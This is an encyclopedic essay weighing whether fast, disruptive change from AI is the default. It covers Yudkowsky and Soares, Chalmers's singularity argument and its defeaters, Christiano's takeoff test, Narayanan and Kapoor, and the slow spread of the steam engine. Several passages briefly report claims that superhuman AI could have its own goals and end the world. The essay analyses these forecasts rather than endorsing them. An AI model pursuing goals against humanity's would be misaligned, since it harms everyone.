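# The argument that rapid, disruptive change from AI is the default outcome

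## The argument and the ideas it relies on

People who argue that rapid, disruptive change is the default outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that, unless something prevents it, AI will overturn established work, institutions and the distribution of power faster than people can adjust. They think a future much like the present would need a special cause. They usually argue from history, especially the steam engine and the Industrial Revolution. Their opponents conclude from the same history that new technologies take decades to spread and that AI will too.

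Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case briefly in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. The page is an answer to readers who find the subject too strange to be true. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the forecasters' rule of thumb "nothing ever happens" works very well most of the time, but they argue that it fails at the moments that matter most, and give the steam engine as an example. Their chart tracks five measures from 1000 BCE to the late twentieth century: life expectancy, economic output per person, energy use, the share of people living above extreme poverty and the share living in a democracy. The lines are almost flat until about 1800 and then rise steeply.

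General AI, meaning AI that can work in any field as people can, seems to them "at least as consequential as the Industrial Revolution", for two reasons. First, it would speed up invention itself. Machines can run much faster than brains, and people (later the machines themselves) can keep improving them, whereas the human brain stayed the same through all of recorded engineering. Second, sufficiently capable AIs would probably have goals of their own, which would make them more like a new species than a new tool. To argue that the change could be fast, they point to a pattern in earlier changes. Life reshaped the Earth quickly by geological standards, humans did so by evolutionary standards, and industry did so by the standards of everything before it. They only ask readers to take seriously the possibility that machines working at machine speed could repeat this by industrial standards.

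Laid out in steps, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Technology has sometimes broken with the past.
2. AI belongs with those cases, and not with the many inventions that changed less.
3. AI would act faster than they did.
4. AI will reach human ability and pass it.
5. Nothing will interrupt this.

The conclusion needs all five. Take away the first and there is no precedent to set against "nothing ever happens". Without the second, AI is one more useful invention, and without the third it is a second Industrial Revolution, spread over generations. If AI stalls below human ability, the two reasons that Yudkowsky and Soares give for its importance lose most of their force. And an interruption, which the philosopher David Chalmers would call a defeater, stops the process whatever AI could otherwise have done. Chains like this are weaker than they feel. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent,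 assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only 33 percent. At 90 percent apiece the figure is 59. (Neither number is the probability of drastic change as such, which could also come by some other route, for example through AI that never quite matches people.)

The page supports some of these premises better than others. On the fourth, Yudkowsky and Soares write that believing in a "normal" future seems to require believing that machines will never surpass human intelligence. It doesn't require this, because a person can expect machines to surpass humans and still expect a familiar world for decades, either because the machines arrive late or because firms and governments are slow to adopt them. The fifth premise is a condition, and the book treats it as one. A *Book review* on GreaterWrong quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe where events lead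 "if people and countries change nothing" about their handling of AI, and add that they cannot say when this will happen.

The third premise also has a gap, because a process can be fast by an old standard and still leave people time to adjust. Industry was fast compared with farming, but it took generations. The pattern supports disruption only because the standard is now higher. An industrial economy already changes a great deal within one lifetime, so a process that looks fast by comparison would have to work in years. The examples also suffer from selection bias, since life, humans and industry are included because they reshaped the world, and no one lists the new processes that didn't.

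### Growth rates and comparison cases

Much of the dispute is about the speed of change, which is usually measured by economic growth. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. At a constant rate, output doubles at regular intervals, because each year's growth enlarges the base for the next. The length of that interval, called the doubling time, is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) for a growth rate *g*. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent, in under 3. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time of world output at roughly 25 years. Over 18 years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year gets 70 percent larger, while one growing at 30 percent gets more than a hundred times larger.

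Economists use the term general-purpose technology for the few inventions, such as steam power and electricity, that spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't establish the second premise, because opponents of the argument call it that too. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and therefore expect it to follow a similar course.

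The two sides disagree about which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases to which one compares a new case in order to estimate how it will go. The choice can settle the answer in advance. Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane and the step from chimpanzees to humans, all of which look sudden. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about this for years, prefers ships, computers, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution, which look gradual. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange "reference class tennis" because there are so many things to compare AI with that either side can always respond with another example.

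### A smooth curve and a familiar future

"Continuity" has two meanings in this debate, and people confuse them. It can mean that a quantity follows a smooth curve, or that the future resembles the present in its institutions, work and pace of change. The first does not imply the second. A textbook by the French AI safety center CeSIA accordingly treats the speed of AI progress and its continuity as separate questions.

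Christiano's test for a "slow takeoff" illustrates the difference. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. It counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, more than six times the present rate, even though this counts as slow. An economy that doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one would pass the test. After those fifteen years, when someone who started work at the beginning would be in mid-career, it would be sixteen times its original size. Growth at 3 percent would have made it about one and a half times as large.

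A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be disruptive. Christiano expects one because he thinks a cruder version of a thing is easier to build than the finished version, and a cruder general AI would have almost as much impact. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he concludes that weaker systems will already have transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist. He therefore expects more upheaval sooner than people who expect a fast takeoff, who picture something closer to ordinary life until shortly before the most powerful systems arrive.

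*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research project AI Impacts, examines estimates of world output since prehistory for any time when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times as many. It lists only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not among them, so by Christiano's measure the favorite example of a break with the past was a slow takeoff. It therefore can't be cited as proof that change comes as a jump, but it does show that a history of smooth growth in output doesn't rule out drastic change.

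Smooth progress can still feel abrupt to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still too steep to ski down safely. Astral Codex Ten also gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. In the economic model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, without any sudden leap.

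### Capability, output and social order

Christiano's test covers only economic output. What AI systems can do, how much the economy produces, and who works, governs and holds power may each change at a different speed, so "rapid change" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is changing.

AI systems keep reaching top scores on new tests, while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) traces this gap partly to the tests themselves, which favor tasks that are easy to grade. OpenAI expects a similar gap in its own research. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress below what one would expect from those gains.

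Such a gap can close abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 1 percent of output and quadruples every year, as it has been doing for some time, while the rest grows at 3 percent. Total output then grows by 6 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third, and more than doubles in the fourth. No four-year doubling comes before that one-year doubling, so this counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Someone watching only total output would have had perhaps two years' notice.

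Society could change later than technology and the economy, or sooner. Michael Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, objects to animal advocates who expect AI to solve the technical problem of growing meat from cells but expect today's farm lobby to block the product. Dickens writes that assuming institutions will stay the same is still a prediction. A commenter called titotal replied that technologies advance unevenly, and that a person from 1965 would be baffled by a world with immensely powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Yudkowsky worries instead that AI could end the world at a time when ordinary buyers still have no self-driving cars, because regulators can keep such cars off the road for years but a catastrophe doesn't need their approval. In that case, there would be no warning in the growth figures.

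### AI and its forecasters in December 2026

AI systems can now do long stretches of skilled work alone, most reliably where someone can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes about half the time. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best model in January 2026 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and a successor had one of about twelve, though the range for the second estimate was 5 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length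 doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

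People who accept the claim disagree about dates and about how it ends. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be building its own successors by 2028. Dickens sees only two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows or people stop it, and one in which the world becomes radically strange. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, published by Second Thoughts, finds a strong case for upheaval within fifty years, provided that "we don't stop the train", though its author usually writes against predictions of upheaval in the next few years. None of them has to accept the further thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that the case for that thesis is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor are the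 best-known opponents of the claim itself. In May 2026, Thompson quoted evidence for their side from the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not perform any job from 2022 from end to end, not even translation or customer support.

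## What "default" means

Supporters and opponents of the claim both describe their own expectation as the default. This is easy to do because "default" has at least four meanings: the most probable outcome, the continuation of a trend, what happens if nobody intervenes, and the view that stands until someone disproves it.

These meanings often differ. A burst appendix usually kills if nobody operates, but most patients recover because surgeons operate. A child may have grown two inches a year since starting school, but no one expects that trend to continue until the age of thirty. A court must acquit if the prosecutor fails to prove guilt, even if the judge thinks the defendant probably did it. The law makes innocence the default by putting the burden of proof on the prosecutor, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

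For an argument about AI, the most useful meaning of "default outcome" is what to expect if nothing on a stated list of interruptions occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way in their book. Such an outcome need not be the most probable one. AI improves only because companies keep paying for it and researchers keep working on it, so "if nobody intervenes" has to mean that they carry on as they are.

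An argument for one of these meanings can be mistaken for an argument for another. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, has extremely capable AI arriving in 2027. Its authors thought this plausible but faster than they expected, though the title is easily read as a forecast. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay written jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor, three of them give their median dates for strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans. The medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 some months later.

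In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that people from the *AI 2027* side often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. Their questioners then ask about 2035 or 2045, and consider the lack of a scenario for those years a defect. But Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so anyone who reads it only as a forecast will find it incomplete.

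### Chalmers's argument and its exceptions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the exceptions part of the argument. His subject is the intelligence explosion, in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent still, and so on. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

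1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will come soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will come soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps together, which he also puts within centuries, give or take an extra century. He chose these periods to be cautious. I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that the singularity would arrive by 2021. Because the argument allows centuries, it gives little support to a prediction of upheaval by 2035 and is consistent with 2050 looking familiar. Separately, Chalmers said in 2010 that he thought human-level AI more likely than not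 before 2100, but that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument about the brain. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as a person, which is all he requires of intelligence here. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people create AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but no one knows how to improve that method so that it reliably produces geniuses, whereas people can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. For the third premise, Chalmers relies on Good's idea that more intelligent designers build more intelligent machines.

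All of this concerns what people and machines will be *able* to do. To get to what they *will* do, Chalmers assumes that anyone who has a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favorable. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines don't want to take the next step, or where someone stops them. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war that destroys the technology.

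Chalmers rejects a broader definition of a defeater, as anything that would prevent a singularity, because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial. The conclusion would then be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which one could claim about almost anything. On his narrower definition, the conclusion can be false. Suppose people keep trying for centuries, with plenty of money and no wars, but machine intelligence levels off slightly above the human level because each improvement leads to a smaller one. His conclusion would then be false, because there would be no superintelligence even though no defeater had occurred.

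The line is not perfectly sharp, because a shortage of resources could count either as a circumstance that keeps people from using a capacity or as a sign that they never had it. Chalmers concedes this in a footnote and says it won't matter much for his purposes. It matters more to anyone checking the argument against events, because a shortage would leave the argument intact on the first reading but refute a premise on the second.

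The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York before the paper came out. On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ or AI++ and had given no reasons for his premises. He also said that without a classification and analysis of the defeaters, the whole argument came to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". A commenter said that Chalmers does define the terms and linked to a video of one of his talks. *The Singularity, Again*, a post on a philosophy blog, accuses Pigliucci of a very poor grasp of the argument.

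The paper gives the definitions, whatever Chalmers said that day. It also answers Pigliucci's worry that no one can measure intelligence well enough to tell AI+ from AI++. Chalmers shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that helps whoever has it create systems with more of it, and other abilities that rise along with it.

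Pigliucci's complaint about defeaters is partly a misreading. Chalmers uses the word for events and decisions that stop people or machines from doing what they could have done, not for evidence that proves a claim false. But Pigliucci was right that a good deal depends on them. Chalmers sorts defeaters into kinds but doesn't say how probable any of them is. He writes that nothing internal to AI can exclude them, and that people would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds.

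### From a sound argument to a forecast

Without those probabilities, no forecast follows. Suppose that Chalmers is right at every step, so that superintelligence is certain to arrive if no defeater occurs. Suppose also that there are five possible defeaters, that each has a 20 percent chance of occurring, and that they are independent, meaning that one of them makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that none occurs is

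0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

In this example, the odds are about two to one against superintelligence even though the argument is sound. Assigning 80 percent to each of the five premises in the case for rapid change produces the same figure, but those percentages reflect doubt about the reasoning, which this example takes as given. For superintelligence to be more likely than not, each of the five defeaters would need a chance below about 13 percent.

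Real interruptions are unlikely to be independent. A war might cut off the supply of computer chips and also persuade governments to ban further research. With five interruptions that each have a 20 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 80 percent if they always occurred together and zero if no two could occur together. The individual probabilities therefore aren't enough to calculate this chance, and anyone who multiplies the chances of avoiding each interruption should explain why the interruptions are independent.

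What counts as an interruption also depends on the period a forecast covers. A fifty-year setback would barely affect Chalmers's claim about the coming centuries, but it would make a forecast for the 2030s wrong. Many more events therefore count as interruptions for someone who predicts change within ten years.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on the paper, including one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before a singularity. Chalmers replies "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and says he is happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That conclusion is compatible with Prinz's suggestion, because such a catastrophe would be a defeater. A reader who comes away from the paper thinking that superintelligence is probable has added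 the belief that defeaters are improbable. Chalmers leans that way himself, since he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any, but this is his own judgment and doesn't follow from the argument.

### Narayanan's opposite default

The case for gradual change can take the same form. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, Narayanan (2026) says that "AI as normal technology" is the correct way to think about AI's effects "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. He puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but considers such technologies normal because society takes decades to reorganize around them. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight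 First Amendment Institute essay that introduced the phrase, counts electricity and the internet as normal too.

Chalmers expects superintelligence unless something stops it, and Narayanan expects gradual change unless something breaks the pattern. These claims are compatible because Narayanan is talking about the next couple of decades, while Chalmers allows centuries. Even over the same period, they could both be true, since neither covers cases where its own exception applies.

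Narayanan's exception risks the triviality that Chalmers avoided. In the keynote he describes the discontinuity as one that leads to future effects of AI "looking very different from past impacts". If that were the definition, the thesis would be that AI's effects will resemble those of the past unless they don't. He and Kapoor partly admit this in the *Guide*, where they say that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and call it a very weak claim. The thesis becomes stronger when they say what would *not* count as an exception. Narayanan argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that self-improving AI wouldn't automatically be superintelligent or transform the economy. Events in the next few years might show those claims to be false.

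In Asterisk, both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. (The *AI 2027* camp adds that the change might begin somewhat before strong AGI.) They disagree about whether companies will do this, and calling either expectation the default doesn't settle the question. The *AI 2027* camp thinks it is more likely than not, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because building it would require a slow exchange with the real world.

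Opinions on whether the exception is near have since moved further apart. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), a technology podcast host, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Narayanan, commenting on a chart of how much of its work Anthropic has automated, points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, and their output has not increased dramatically. He says this "should be our default expectation" as AI takes over the tasks of AI research, though the precedent is no guarantee. "Default" here means the continuation of a short pattern, since many of those companies reached that point only within the past year.

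### Who owes the proof

Each side can also say that the burden of proof lies with the other. Pigliucci held that whoever makes a novel claim must give positive reasons for it. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, agrees that the burden once lay with people who expected great things of AI, but thinks it has moved to those who say AI can't do some particular thing. That may be right about what AI can do, but it doesn't settle how fast offices, laws and factories will change in response, which is the point on which Narayanan bases his case.

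Chalmers asks opponents to say which step fails or which defeater they expect, and he asks proponents to argue that there will be no such obstacle. Thorstad (2022) meets the demand on opponents in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he objects to the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion and concludes that Chalmers fails to overcome the case for skepticism. Of the seven commentators Chalmers counted as wholehearted skeptics, only three engaged with his arguments in detail.

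Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* tries to work out how large the burden of proof is. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had shared the common reaction that forecasts of world-changing AI are too wild to believe. He thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, someone who hears that a startup will be the next Google thinks of the huge number of startups that were not. This gives a prior, the probability one assigns before looking at the specific evidence.

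Under Bayes's rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a lower prior therefore has a heavier burden of proof, because it needs a larger multiplier to reach the same odds.

Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15 to 30 percent. If humanity's whole history will last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most important, the prior probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization will last for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that this century comes so early that it should not be treated as a random draw. Suppose the most important century is the one in which people launch a stable civilization across the galaxy, and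 there is a 10 percent chance that they will do so within the next 10,000 years. Each of those hundred centuries then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. To get from there to 15 percent, the evidence must be about 176 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Karnofsky accepts that a burden of proof remains, and adds that the present is also unusual because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history.

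A second starting point gives a much lighter burden. An Open Philanthropy report estimates the chance of AGI from the viewpoint of someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort has gone into building AGI and that no one has succeeded. The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has not happened in *n* years has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. After 65 years without AGI, the rule gives about a 19 percent chance of AGI in the following fifteen years. That is generous, since the same rule would have given even odds of success in the first year. The report's adapted methods give 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

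Karnofsky himself put the chance of transformative AI, a closely related idea, at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Moving from 20 percent to two thirds takes evidence that is only eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The 20 percent prior deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are, so everything they have learned to do since 2021 can count as part of that evidence. AI could transform the world without making this the most important century of all, so a skeptic can't demand as much evidence for the first claim as for the second. But the prior is for such AI arriving by 2100, and someone who predicts upheaval within five years has to start from a lower number.

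Karnofsky considers two more starting points, and both depend on how one reads the past. Growth looks steady over the past two hundred years, which makes a sudden rise seem unlikely, but over all of history it has mostly accelerated. Past excitement about AI looks like a long series of false alarms if one counts every forecast, but Karnofsky finds that among forecasts of human-level AI, the exaggeration was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. Choosing between these readings requires historical evidence, because no rule of argument settles it.

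He also distrusts objections that would apply to any dramatic claim, because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a habit of thought that would reliably convince them otherwise must be faulty. But someone who dismisses every such claim will be wrong only about the rare one that is true. Whether that is a bad habit depends on how much harm the one mistake does, much as the standard of proof in a criminal court depends on the harm of a wrongful conviction. The burden of proof therefore varies with the decision. Chalmers replies that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century justifies having at least a hundred people think hard about it now. Someone who proposes to close a university or halt an industry because of the same forecast would need much stronger evidence.

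## What the steam engine changed, and how fast

People on both sides of this dispute cite the steam engine, because its long history includes examples that support each side. In 1698, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump for draining mines. It sucked water up by condensing steam in a closed vessel, then used pressurized steam to force the water higher, but the boilers and joints of the time could not safely hold that pressure. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 avoided the problem by using steam at atmospheric pressure. The steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam transferred the movement to a pump.

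Newcomen's engine used a lot of fuel because each jet of water cooled the cylinder along with the steam, and the next stroke had to heat the metal again. Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts its coal consumption at about 30 pounds per horsepower. (Crafts prints this as a yearly figure, but it only makes sense as an hourly one.) It paid only where coal was cheap and the work was valuable, which usually meant pumping water out of coal mines. The engine also moved only up and down, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill and let it fall onto a water wheel.

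In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and cut coal use to 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. The savings depended on a tight seal around the piston, and no workshop could bore a large cylinder accurately enough until John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the mid-1770s. In the 1780s Watt found ways to turn the piston's stroke into smooth rotation, so an engine could drive machinery directly.

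Watt's engines worked at low pressure and were too heavy to move themselves. High-pressure steam gets more power out of a smaller engine, and Richard Trevithick used it to run a locomotive on rails in 1804. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive enough to make them worthwhile. They weren't worth buying for textile mills until the Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. Coal use dropped to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

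Railways spread faster than steam engines in factories. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the capital in its railways equaled 30 percent of a year's national output.

Elsewhere steam spread slowly. In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and water wheels 120,000. The two were equal in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each, and by 1870 steam supplied about 2 million horsepower and water 230,000. Even then, mining and cotton accounted for almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used almost none. In the United States, steam overtook water power only in the 1860s. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, so farmers kept plowing with horses until the gasoline tractor arrived in the early twentieth century,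 about two centuries after Newcomen's engine of 1712. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods to and from the stations.

### Three thousand years on one chart

The same events look sudden on a chart that covers enough time. Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) tracks six measures of human welfare and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. Five of them, including life expectancy and democracy, also appear in Yudkowsky and Soares's chart. The sixth is war-making capacity, which Muehlhauser uses as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there.

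All six measures changed little for about 2,800 years, then turned sharply upward between roughly 1800 and 1870. Before industry, average life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years; by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Nothing else in recorded history changed these measures as much, including the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people.

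Muehlhauser's chart looks dramatic partly because of its scale. On an ordinary scale, anything that grows by a constant percentage looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, even though its growth rate never changes. On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage is a straight line. The bend between 1800 and 1870 still appears on a logarithmic version of the chart, so growth did speed up.

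The data for the flat part are poor. Historians think life expectancy used to fluctuate between 25 and 30, so Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line through that range. The poverty estimates start in 1820. The democracy ratings start in 1800, and the zero for every earlier year is an assumption. The historian Ian Morris's figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of East and West. Happiness and the quality of social life are missing because nobody measured them, and Muehlhauser tried to chart slavery but gave up. Better data would probably make the early lines bumpier, but such errors can't account for a doubling of life expectancy.

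Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the bend in the chart, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Growth was also slower over a single lifetime than the sharp bend suggests. If world output per person was 200 in 1800, its rise to 300 by 1850 averaged 0.8 percent a year. Growth then averaged 1.6 percent a year over the next fifty years and 2.3 percent in the twentieth century.

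### Slower growth in Britain

Britain industrialized first, so any sudden jump in growth should be clearest there. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), built new indexes of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than estimates from the 1950s and 1960s implied. Economic historians of those decades believed growth had jumped in the late eighteenth century, just after Watt's patent and the first spinning machines. Older indexes had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which grew much faster than other industries. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing, and trades such as brewing, milling and leather-working changed far less.

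The revision implied that the eighteenth century was richer than historians had thought. They had little reason to change their estimates for the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth meant a higher starting point. Harley concluded that industrial output around 1750 was nearly twice what others had assumed, and Crafts independently reached similar results. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* gives his revised growth rates for national product per head as 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35 percent from 1780 to 1801. Watt's engine and the spinning machines arrived between these two periods and made almost no difference to the average growth rate.

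Some historians objected to the revision. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that national averages hide the real upheaval, such as the rise of whole industrial regions and the growing use of women's and children's labor. They also argued that the statisticians had assumed slow growth in the trades they could not measure. Their first point is a good reason not to treat growth as a measure of disruption, but the revised view of growth has held up. According to Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, that view is now part of the consensus, and much of the most important recent research concerns the centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

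Those centuries were not stagnant either. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use only wages and population, and put the start earlier still. In an economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers means less land for each and therefore lower wages. As long as productivity stays the same, wages and population should move along a single curve. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which they could do only if productivity was growing.

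Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of this productivity growth to 1600, more than a century before Newcomen's engine, so steam can't have started it. They estimate that productivity grew about 2 percent per decade until 1800, a rate at which it doubles in 350 years, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860, a rate at which it doubles in about 140. Growth did accelerate at about the time people usually say it did, but it stayed slow.

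### How much of the growth came from steam

Crafts estimated steam's own contribution with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. He counts two effects of steam, the first being that workers had more steam power to use. To measure this, he multiplies the growth rate of horsepower per worker by the share of national income earned from steam engines. The second effect is that steam power got cheaper. Here he multiplies the saving per horsepower by the horsepower in use, expresses the result as a share of national output, and spreads it over the years in question.

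For engines in mines and factories between 1870 and 1910, the calculation goes like this. Horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and the engines earned 2.2 percent of national income, which gives 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Meanwhile the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. On 9.66 million horsepower that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of output, which comes to about 0.05 points a year over the forty years. The total is 0.14. Crafts treats railways in the same way. His results, in percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker, are:

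| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
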